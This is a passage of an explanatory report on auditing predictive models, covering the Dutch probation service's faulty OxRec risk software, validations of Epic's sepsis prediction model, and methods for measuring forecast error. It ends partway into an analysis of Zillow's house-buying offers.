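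The figures don't support applying the 21% to 43,500 uses a year and concluding that some 9,000 people a year received the wrong category. The Inspectorate's account of its method describes a data set of all possible combinations and mentions no weighting by how often each occurs. If there was no weighting, the 21% is a share of possible profiles, each counted once, however rare. For every male profile, such a data set contains an otherwise identical female one, although women made up only 6% of the prisoners in the Dutch validation study.

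The lack of weighting matters most for the swap, whose effect depends on how long someone was in prison. The table applies the faults to the people in that validation study, who were assessed in 2011 and 2012.

| Group | People in the study | Formula the software would have used | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-prisoners | 6,329 | Prisoners' | Too high |
| Prisoners, under six months | 6,938 | Prisoners' | None |
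| Prisoners, six months or more | 1,962 | Non-prisoners' | Too low |

(For another 172 prisoners the length of imprisonment was unknown.) In this group, the swap would have raised the estimated risk of about three times as many people as it lowered. This is only a rough guide, because today's mix of cases may differ and the wrong drug parameter pushed some scores down. But it casts doubt on one of the best-known findings. DutchNews.nl (2026) quoted the inspectors as saying that "in most cases" the estimated risk was lower than the real one. That is true of the simulated combinations, but overestimates may have been more common among the people whom probation workers actually assessed.

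The Inspectorate's "correct" calculation included two variables that the Dutch version deliberately leaves out, migration background and severe mental disorder. The 21% therefore reflects both coding mistakes and that design choice, and it would probably have been somewhat different if the Inspectorate had tested the code against only the published Dutch formulas.

The choice of benchmark also explains how OxRec could be wrong every time. The developers left out migration background because using it could amount to discrimination. To compensate, they gave everyone 30.75% of the parameter for migrants, the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners. The parameter is −0.1275, so this produces the 0.039 in the formula. A person either has a migration background or doesn't, so every score differs from the one the full model would have given. But in the general reoffending formulas, this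 changes the two-year risk by at most about one percentage point for people without a migration background and three for people with one. For many short-term prisoners, it may have been the only error.

The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), is less precise than the full text. It gives the share of incorrect risk assessments as "approximately a quarter" and applies that figure to the probation services' recommendations. The figure may be the share of cases in which at least one of the general and violent categories was wrong, which would have to lie between 21% and 27%. Even then, it would describe combinations of answers, and the Inspectorate did not examine how the scores affected any recommendation.

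Running the cases stored since 2018 through corrected software would give a much better figure. It would show how many people received the wrong category and whether that category was too high or too low, but not whether anyone received different advice. The necessary records probably exist, since the Inspectorate notes that the probation services could have retrained the model on the data they had collected since 2018.

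### Definitions and population

Correct code can still produce poor estimates if users define the inputs differently from the developers. According to the Inspectorate, probation staff defined 11 of the 13 variables differently from the original study. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, volunteering and looking after one's children count too. Unemployment raises the score, so a Dutch volunteer gets a lower score based on how paid work affected Swedish prisoners. Volunteering may have the same effect, but the Swedish data can't show that.

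Several other definitions had also changed. The Dutch validation study replaced a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder with an item recording that someone drank a lot, and calculated the neighbourhood score from five statistics instead of eight. Comparing how common each answer is in the old and new data is a quick way to spot such changes, but it would miss the one in the alcohol item, which applied to 21% of Dutch prisoners and 22% of Swedish ones. The difference in education was much larger, with 48% of the Swedish prisoners in the lowest category against 19% of the Dutch. Fazel and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the definitions.

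"High risk" can also mean different things on different tools. On STATIC-99R, it starts at a 19.6% chance of committing another sexual offence. On OxRec, it starts at 30% for violent reoffending and 50% for general reoffending. Staff using STATIC-99R see only the category, so the Inspectorate fears that they will misread it.

The population had changed even more. The Swedish study covered people leaving prison, whereas the Dutch services score prisoners, convicted people who were never in prison, and suspects not yet convicted. Before the tool was introduced, its developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people. The non-prisoners among them all had at least one previous conviction, so neither the Swedish nor the Dutch group included suspects with no criminal record.

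In that validation study, OxRec ranked people less well than it had in Sweden. The Inspectorate gives an AUC of 0.68 for the Dutch data and 0.75 for the Swedish. OxRec also overestimated risk considerably, because reoffending was less common in the Netherlands, where 44% of prisoners committed a new offence within two years, against 59% in Sweden. The developers therefore recalibrated it by changing the baseline S and scaling all the parameters by the same factor m, but did not re-estimate any parameter. Under the original Swedish formula, the invented man with a risk of 50.4% would have scored about 67%.

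The Inspectorate and the developers disagree about whether recalibrating the model was enough. Fazel and colleagues had planned to re-estimate the parameters only if simpler corrections failed, and after recalibration the predicted number of offences matched the actual number. The Inspectorate objects that the parameters depend on one another, so dropping or redefining one variable affects all the others and the model needs retraining.

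Both have a point, and severe mental disorder shows why. The developers had no Dutch data on it, so the formula treats everyone as free of it. Only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such a disorder, so the omission hardly affects the overall totals. But a man with psychosis receives an estimate that is too low for him, and his probation worker has no box in which to enter the diagnosis. Recalibration can make a model right on average while leaving it wrong for a recognisable group. (In the developers' published table, this omission concerns only the violence formulas.)

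The developers acknowledged that the loose Dutch definitions might have lowered the AUC, and advised using more precise ones in practice. They also noted that rival tools had done worse in the field, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.55 in two Belgian studies. But they were validating their own tool, and they calculated the 0.68 with their own formulas. The probation services' software scored long-term prisoners too low compared with short-term ones, so it may well have ranked people less accurately.

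Checking the inputs can also reveal legal problems. The Inspectorate considers OxRec's neighbourhood score and income level to be probable stand-ins for race or nationality. The standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights allow organisations to use such variables only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the model. In response to earlier criticism, the probation services had said that the neighbourhood score changed results by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectorate observes that the score is therefore unlikely to improve the predictions enough to justify its use.

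### What staff could do about a wrong score

On paper, OxRec had a human checkpoint in every case. Training material told probation workers that the tool supplemented rather than replaced their judgement, and that they could depart from its result. They had to give reasons for doing so and could not simply leave the result out. The software automatically copied the percentage and the category into the report, then immediately asked the worker for their own final judgement. The Inspectorate sees a danger of anchoring here, where people stay close to the first number they see.

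In an internal training podcast, trainers also praised the tool and said that a worker's own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. They said a worker who thought the risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the medium category, and adjust her professional judgement accordingly. This assumes far more precision than the software had, since its typical error for general reoffending in the simulation was about five points.

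Workers could not easily tell when to distrust a score, because the software did not show them how much each answer had contributed and nobody had explained the method well enough. Some of the five workers the Inspectorate interviewed gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, or said it saved them thinking and explaining. Sometimes it settled a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the score. Five people are too few to show how common either attitude was. Cynthia Liem, a professor at Delft University, told the television programme *Nieuwsuur* that algorithms "make it very attractive not to think", DutchNews.nl reported.

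The final judgement matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because, as the Inspectorate accepts, nobody can tell what staff would have decided without the tool. The Inspectorate cites a study by VU University Amsterdam in which the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgement most. For violence, the OxRec score was the strongest influence, though the researchers did not consider the tool decisive overall. Agreement was even higher for the sex-offence tools, at 82.1%, although staff train for about six months to assess such cases.

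The checkpoint did not reveal the swap in seven years, which is unsurprising because probation workers see one case at a time and often never learn whether a client reoffends. A risk of 38% looks plausible for a particular man even when the correct figure is 50%. Only a comparison with the formula, or with the outcomes of many cases, would show that something is wrong. A second worker would not have helped if she saw the same score and also had no way to check it.

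### Is OxRec an AI system?

The probation services had taken no steps to comply with the European Union's AI Act because, they told the Inspectorate, OxRec does not keep learning and so was not AI. The Inspectorate disagrees. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptation is optional. The more important criterion is that the system infers how to produce its output, and OxRec meets it because a computer derived its parameters from the records of 37,100 people. The Inspectorate does not regard the three sex-offence tools as AI, because people devised their scoring rules.

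The Inspectorate's reading seems the more natural one. At first sight, OxRec resembles a system that the Act prohibits, one that predicts crimes by profiling people. The ban does not apply because a probation worker makes the final assessment and does not base it solely on profiling. The Inspectorate therefore classes OxRec as high-risk, and most of the duties apply from August 2030 because the system was already in use. This exception depends on probation workers' judgement, but the Inspectorate suspects that they follow the score too readily.

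### The pause and what nobody can reconstruct

In July 2025 the Inspectorate told the boards of the three organisations about its first findings. The organisations began repairing the software and preparing a privacy assessment that the law had already required. They also started a programme to clarify who was responsible for the algorithms, because no single person or body had been. They corrected the swap in the autumn, but staff went on using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's findings became public. At the usual rate, they used it about 25,000 more times after the Inspectorate first warned the boards.

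The Inspectorate had been cautious about stopping OxRec. It considered it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible and suspend OxRec if that took too long. But it had not studied the effects of a suspension, and the probation services warned of serious disruption. In written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen defended the delay, arguing that a responsible pause required new working arrangements for many employees and had not been possible any earlier. That may be true of a full suspension, but warning staff which groups received scores that were too high or too low would have taken only days.

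Since the pause, probation workers have assessed risk using the structured questionnaire and their own judgement, which the service had previously likened to a coin toss when unaided. The government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), mentions a second reader or review by colleagues as possible quality safeguards. It gives no evidence that this way of assessing risk is more accurate than OxRec. The sex-offence tools remain in use.

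It is not known whether the faults changed any advice or sentence. The Inspectorate did not investigate this, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid considers it impossible to establish, because each recommendation rested on a human judgement that nobody can now reconstruct. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether the government knew of anyone whom a court had demonstrably punished too heavily because of the algorithms' estimates, and Van Bruggen answered no. That answer is weak evidence that nobody was, since the government had just ruled out tracing such effects. If workers had recorded their own judgement both before and after seeing the score, the probation services would at least know how often the score changed their minds.

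The probation services want to bring OxRec back once they have made all the improvements. OxRec's status in the Algorithm Register changed from "In use" to "In development" in February 2026. Before staff use it again, the services are to verify all the software, investigate the two disputed variables and examine whether the AI Act applies. The ministry's letter specifically mentions the repair of the swap but not of the six-month rule, so the verification should include the case of a short-term prisoner. Van Bruggen expected to update parliament in autumn 2026 on progress.

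## Measuring how far the forecasts missed

The Dutch Inspectorate compared OxRec's scores with those that correct software would have produced. That comparison doesn't show whether the correct scores would have been accurate, which requires outcomes analysis. In this analysis, reviewers reconstruct the model's original predictions, match them with the actual outcomes, and compare the errors with those of a simple benchmark. They then break the errors down by period, by type of case and, if the model scores people, by group.

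### Rebuilding the forecasts

The best evidence of an old forecast is the estimate stored on the day it was made. If the car company didn't store its estimates, the reviewers have to rerun the frozen copy of the model on the old inputs, a method statisticians call backtesting.

The main danger in a backtest is using information from after the forecast date. Suppose the pricing model looks up the average auction price of each make over the past 30 days. If the reviewers rerun March's cars in July and the lookup returns July's averages, the model will appear to have predicted a fall in prices that it missed. Retraining on data up to June causes the same problem, because that data includes what March's cars sold for. To test a new version fairly, the reviewers fit it to data up to the end of February and forecast March, then add March's data and forecast April, and so on.

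When the reviewers attach the outcomes, they should use one definition throughout. The price a buyer paid and the price after repair costs are different outcomes, and the developers fitted the model to only one of them. The reviewers should keep cars without an outcome in the data and mark them as unsold.

### Errors in prices and quantities

Call the error e the forecast minus the outcome, so that a positive error means the forecast was too high. For n cases, with Σ meaning the sum over all of them:

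- mean error = Σe / n
- mean absolute error = Σ|e| / n
- scaled error = the model's mean absolute error / a naive forecast's mean absolute error

The mean error shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute error shows the typical size of the errors. The scaled error shows whether the model was worth having by comparing its errors with those of a naive forecast, which anyone could make without a model. For a car's price, a naive forecast might be last month's average for cars of the same make and age. For a shop's demand, it might be last week's sales or sales in the same week last year. The figures below are for five of the company's cars, in euros.

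| Car | Model's estimate | Naive forecast | Resale price | Model's error | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 9,600 | 9,300 | +700 | +300 |
| B | 14,000 | 13,700 | 13,100 | +900 | +600 |
| C | 6,000 | 5,600 | 6,200 | −200 | −600 |
| D | 22,000 | 21,600 | 20,900 | +1,100 | +700 |
| E | 8,000 | 8,300 | 7,500 | +500 | +800 |

The model's mean error is €600 and its mean absolute error is €680, so nearly all the error is in one direction. The naive forecast has a mean absolute error of €600, which makes the model's scaled error 1.13. A scaled error above 1 means that the naive forecast was more accurate on average.

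The model may still be useful, because its estimates seem to capture something about individual cars that the averages miss. Subtracting €600 from each estimate would have cut the model's mean absolute error to €360. Subtracting the naive forecast's own mean error, also €360, would have cut that forecast's mean absolute error only to €408. But five cars are far too few to be sure, and nobody knew the right correction in advance.

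Reviewers who compare errors across cheap and expensive cars often divide each error by the resale price. The same method works badly for demand forecasts, because the divisor would be zero in any week when a shop sells none of an item. Scaling by a naive forecast usually avoids this problem.

### Do the intervals hold what they should?

Some models give a range as well as a single figure. If the car model gives 90% intervals, about 90% of resale prices should fall inside them. The share that actually does is called the interval coverage. The Basel Committee's count of exceptions is the same kind of test, but for a one-sided limit.

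Suppose 410 of 500 resale prices fall inside their 90% intervals, so coverage is 82%. If the intervals were right and the cars independent, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points. The 8-point shortfall is about six standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

But used-car prices tend to fall together, so the cars are probably not independent. Suppose the company sold 50 cars at each of ten auctions. If the correlation between any two cars at the same auction is 0.2, the 500 cars provide about as much information as 46 independent ones (500 / (1 + 49 × 0.2)). The standard error rises to 4.4 points, so the shortfall is only 1.8 standard errors and could well be bad luck.

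Counting the misses at each auction is more informative than either calculation. If 70 of the 90 misses come from two auctions, coverage was 30% on those two days and 95% on the other eight. In that case, the intervals were wide enough for a normal market but far too narrow for a falling one, so widening them all slightly would be the wrong fix. The reviewers should also report the average width, because an interval from €0 to €100,000 would cover every car the company buys without being useful.

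### Measures for probabilities

Let p be the predicted probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above.

- AUC = (pairs in which the case with the event has the higher score + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one case with the event and one without.
- Calibration slope and intercept come from fitting log-odds(actual risk) = a + b × log-odds(p) to the outcomes. The slope b should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. For the intercept, reviewers usually fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which should be 0. A negative a means that the predictions are too high on average.
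- Brier score = Σ(p − y)² / n. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.
- Sensitivity = flagged cases with the event / all cases with the event.
- Specificity = unflagged cases without the event / all cases without the event.
- Positive predictive value = flagged cases with the event / all flagged cases.

The last three depend on the threshold for flagging a case, so they describe the model and the decision rule together.

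Suppose the clinic's model gives three groups of 100 patients an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of missing their appointments, and 80, 50 and 20 patients in those groups do miss them. Someone then lowers every score by 0.69 on the log-odds scale, which halves the odds and changes the predictions to 67%, 33% and 11%. The clinic double-books the slot of anyone whose predicted chance is above 40%.

| Measure | Original scores | Lowered scores |
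|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments predicted (150 occurred) | 150 | 111 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.69 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Sensitivity at the 40% threshold | 87% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value at the 40% threshold | 65% | 80% |

The AUC doesn't change because every patient keeps the same place in the ranking. (OxRec's recalibration for the Netherlands also kept the ranking within each formula the same.) But the clinic now double-books 100 slots instead of 200 and misses nearly half of the absent patients. A supplier who reports only the AUC has not shown that the clinic can use the probabilities as they stand.

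The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, but it also depends on how common the event is. If 6.6% of patients have an illness, a forecast of 6.6% for everybody scores 0.062. That looks far better than the clinic's 0.190, but the forecast doesn't help identify which patients are ill. Reviewers should compare a Brier score with the score of that constant forecast on the same cases.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

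In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model.

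The researchers used the records of about 38,500 stays by adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of them. They left out patients on wards where the model was already sending alerts, since the alerts might have changed the outcome. They measured an AUC of 0.63 for the model, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

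According to Fierce Healthcare, the positive predictive value was 12%. Readers can check this from the prevalence (2,552 of 38,500, or 6.6%), the sensitivity (33%) and the specificity (83%).

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Of 1,000 stays, 66 involve sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 159 (17%) of the other 934. That makes 181 flagged stays, matching the reported 18%, and 12% of those (22 / 181) involve sepsis. This share is low partly because sepsis is rare. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, it would be 33% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

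The most useful comparison was between the model and the doctors. The model flagged only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. For most of the others, either the doctors would have been treating the patient already when the alert came, or there would have been no alert.

Epic answered that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that the Michigan threshold suited a team wanting to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as many cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A difference in what the two sides measured better explains the gap between their AUCs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes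 alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can fit it to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Andrew Wong had also worked on the unfavorable 2021 validation, so bias toward Epic is unlikely to explain the better result.

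These AUCs aren't comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study defined sepsis differently and included many people who went home from the emergency department within hours. Wong and colleagues also ran the old version on the same patients, and its AUCs were only 0.65 to 0.84. At thresholds chosen to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. This is an improvement, though most alerts are still false.

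The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that borrows another's threshold could get very different results. The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers those early scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so if they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70). The model won't help with these patients, though someone who is already septic on arrival arguably doesn't need a forecast.

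Epic says more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. Epic's other prediction tools have not done much better in outside tests. TechTarget describes a review by Northwell Health researchers of 22 external validations, covering 2.3 million patients, in which no Epic tool had an average AUC above 0.79.

There is little evidence that the alerts save lives. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improves outcomes. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts. They consider it highly prone to bias, partly because staff who are looking for sepsis will find milder cases.

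### Where the errors lie

An average over all cases can hide a group for which the model works badly and make the model look better than it is for the cases that matter. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version, without showing its scores to staff, on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below those who did. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

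The model's performance also depends on the type of hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study that found the first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that the model will work well at a hospital that treats the sickest people.

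Age is a clear example of a difference between groups. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The results below use the same threshold for everyone.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
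| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The model missed about two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for almost a third of the old patients without it. Its AUC for the young patients is excellent, so the misses in that group come from the threshold, which a hospital could change. The model is worse at ranking the oldest patients by risk, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

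To look for drift, reviewers can calculate the same measures for each week or month. Dutta and colleagues did so over almost six months and saw no decline. For the car company, a table of mean errors by month and price band would probably show more than any single figure. But when reviewers check many groups, some may look bad by chance. With 20 independent groups and a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A group with a real problem should look bad in both halves of the data.

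### Outcomes that arrive late

The company buys 1,000 cars in June. By the end of July it has sold 600 of them, and their estimates were €300 too high on average. The other 400 sell in the autumn, after price cuts, and their estimates were €1,200 too high on average. A reviewer working in August would report a mean error of €300, but the mean error for all 1,000 cars is €660.

This is the usual pattern, because overpriced cars sell slowly. It also makes a model seem to improve over time. By August nearly all of March's cars have sold, including the overpriced ones, while June's figures include only the cars that sold quickly. To compare months fairly, the reviewers can use only the cars from each month that sold within 30 days, and report the share still unsold. They can also ask dealers for bids on the unsold cars and calculate the error with and without them.

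Forecasts about people can take much longer to check. Reviewers must wait two years to check a two-year reoffending estimate, though OxRec also gives a one-year estimate. Some outcomes are never known. The company doesn't learn the resale price of a car if the seller refused its offer, and an override can also leave an outcome unknown.

### Outcomes that the model has changed

Hospitals want a sepsis alert to prevent the illness it predicts, but successful treatment can make the alert look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and that without treatment 40 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900 would fall seriously ill. The model's actual positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 67%. Doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the illness among them. The records now show only 20 ill patients among the 100, so the positive predictive value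 appears to be 20% and the sensitivity 50%. A reviewer relying on these figures might recommend switching the model off, even though its accuracy has not changed and its alerts helped doctors prevent illness.

The preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) uses simulation to show how treatment prompted by a model's alerts can distort measures of its accuracy. When alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed. If the model influences doctors only through its alerts, it does not affect outcomes among unflagged patients.

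One proposed correction estimates how much illness the alerts prevented and adds it back. In the example, the alerts prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, or 2%, and the model flagged 10% of patients. Dividing 2% by 10% gives 20 percentage points, and adding these to the observed 20% gives the true 40%. The number of prevented cases is hard to estimate because reviewers must rely on patients who did and didn't receive the treatment, and those groups may differ in ways the records don't show. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

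A hospital could instead hide the scores of randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy among them. This gives an unbiased estimate, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put those patients at risk if staff already depend on the model. Running the model before its introduction without showing staff its scores, as Mass General Brigham did, avoids that problem. After a failure, a hospital can no longer do this for the old model, but it can for the replacement.

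A model's output can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for bacteria). If an alert prompts those orders, a patient who merely looked ill may be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts and could have affected the earlier rate in the same way. At the car company, staff might use the estimate to set the asking price, and a high estimate may then raise the resale price a little and hide part of the error.

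Readers often can't judge any of this from reports on medical models. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for such models, doesn't require researchers to explain how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect the results.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

The AUC can be calculated in different ways, as the sepsis studies show. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated it in three ways for the first version, on the same 77,582 stays at Michigan. Tuttle and colleagues did the same for the second version.

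| Evaluation | What counts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues, first version | Highest score at any time before discharge | 0.87 |
| | Highest score before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| | Highest score before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, second version | Highest score per stay, up to the onset of sepsis | 0.86 |
| | Scores hour by hour, against sepsis in the next eight hours | 0.62 |
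| | The same, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the sepsis had begun, so it is weak evidence of forecasting ability. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is more interesting. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability may have come from the doctors' own suspicions. The second version performed better. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 for scores before doctors acted. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss, although their AUC for the main research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis.

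The hourly figure of 0.62 is uncertain evidence of the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues also tested individual scores and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but their hospitals had fitted the model to their own patients, whereas the Boston hospitals used it as supplied. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so high scores in the first hours, when most sepsis occurs, may have raised the AUC less than they otherwise would. The number of false alarms is easier to interpret. Tuttle and colleagues found 6 for every true alert when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they counted individual predictions, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

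The definition of sepsis also affects the result. Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 from the same scores, depending on which of three official or widely used definitions they applied. A supplier could report the highest figure without lying.

Reviewers should choose the measure that suits the decision the model supports. A hospital that wants to warn doctors of sepsis they haven't noticed needs to know how accurate the model is before treatment starts, with the alert threshold and muting it will use. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably count each stay once. The car company loses money on estimates that are too high, so its main measure should be the mean error on the cars it bought, reported with the mean absolute error. If the terms of reference name the main measure before anyone has seen the results, the reviewers can report others without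 letting a favourable one replace it.

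## Finding the cause of the failure, with Zillow's house-price forecasts as the case

Suppose the reviewers have established that the car company's estimates ran €700 too high from March to June, but not why. The accident histories may have gone missing, buyers may have turned away from diesels, or sellers may have accepted only the offers that were too generous. These problems can cost the company the same amount but need different fixes. Retraining the model on newer prices, for instance, would not restore missing accident histories.

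Reviewers can work out beforehand what pattern each possible cause would leave in the records, then run a test to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | Pattern in the records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Large errors cluster around one field, supplier or date | Correct the data and rerun the frozen model. The errors should shrink |
| Drift | Errors grow over the months, for accepted and refused offers alike | Refit the model on the data available before each month. The newer data should have helped |
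| Selection of the cases acted on | Offers are right on average but too high among those that sellers accept | Find out what the refused cars sold for elsewhere, and compare |
| Overlay | Errors jump on the day of the change, by about its size | Take the overlay out of the stored offers and measure again |
| Use beyond the intended purpose | The model does well on the task its developers had in mind and badly on another | Measure the two tasks separately |
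| Delay after the decision | Errors grow with the days a car waits for repairs | Value each car at its planned resale date |
| Plain unpredictability | Errors change direction from one period to the next, and rivals miss too | Try other methods on what the company knew at the time. None should do much better |

Overpriced cars take longer to sell even if nothing delays them, so only the days before the company puts a car on sale are good evidence of delay.

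The explanation that prices were unpredictable deserves the most suspicion, because it leaves nobody at fault and reviewers reach it partly by failing to find another cause. If the previous month's average price would have forecast March prices better than the model did, March prices were not unpredictable.

Two or more causes often operate together, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between selection and overlays is an example that matters for Zillow Offers, the company's house-buying business.

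### How unbiased offers lose money

Suppose a company offers to buy houses that are each worth $300,000. Its offers are right on average, and the errors are normally distributed, with a standard error of 5%, or $15,000. Sellers know exactly what their houses are worth and accept only offers at or above that value. They refuse the half of the offers that are too low, so the company buys only the houses it overvalued. This is adverse selection, in which the better-informed side of a deal chooses which deals go ahead.

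Call the error e (the offer minus the true value) and its standard error σ. The positive errors contribute σ / √(2π) to the average over all offers. They make up half of the offers, so dividing by ½ gives the average among accepted offers:

average of e when e ≥ 0 = σ × √(2 / π) ≈ 0.80 × σ

With σ at $15,000, the company overpays by an average of about $12,000, or 4%, on the houses it buys. The refused offers are too low by the same amount on average, so the mean error across all offers would be zero and would not show the losses on the houses bought.

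An obvious remedy is to lower every offer. If m is the amount the company adds to all its offers (negative for a cut), φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left, then

average overpayment = m + σ × φ(m / σ) / Φ(m / σ)

| Offers | Sellers who accept | Average overpayment | Loss per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | 16% | $7,900 (2.6%) | $1.2 million |
| Unchanged | 50% | $12,000 (4.0%) | $6.0 million |
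| 5% higher | 84% | $19,300 (6.4%) | $16.2 million |

Lower offers reduce the overpayment but don't remove it, and the company loses most of its purchases. A 5% overlay raises the average overpayment by only 2.4 points, because it also attracts sellers who would otherwise have refused, and the company overpays them by less. But the total loss almost triples, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would badly underestimate the overlay's cost.

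In practice, the company benefits because many sellers will take a little less for a quick, certain sale and because it charges a fee. Sellers' uncertainty about the value of their houses also helps the company, but less than one might expect. If sellers' estimates have an independent error of 5%, the same as the company's, the average overpayment on unbiased offers is still 2.8%, or about $8,500, because the company still buys more often when it overestimates a house's value.

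Sellers' errors about what their houses are worth may not be independent of Zillow's. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) compared similar houses for which Zillow's published estimates were too high or too low. Owners of the overestimated houses asked 1.4% more, and buyers paid 1.2% more even after adjusting for the asking price. A seller who shares the company's mistake is less able to exploit it, which weakens the selection effect.

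### How Zillow set its offers

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. Since 2006 it has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of what a home is worth now. In April 2018 it began buying houses, first in Las Vegas and Phoenix, through a program called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers to owners, repaired the houses it bought and resold them, as its rival Opendoor had been doing since 2014.

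A detailed description of the pricing appears in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), in which investors accuse Zillow of misleading them. The complaint is one side's case. It relies heavily on press reports and five anonymous former employees, and no court has decided whether its allegations are true. It describes the usual process as follows:

1. The Zestimate supplied a starting value.
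2. Pricing analysts adjusted it.
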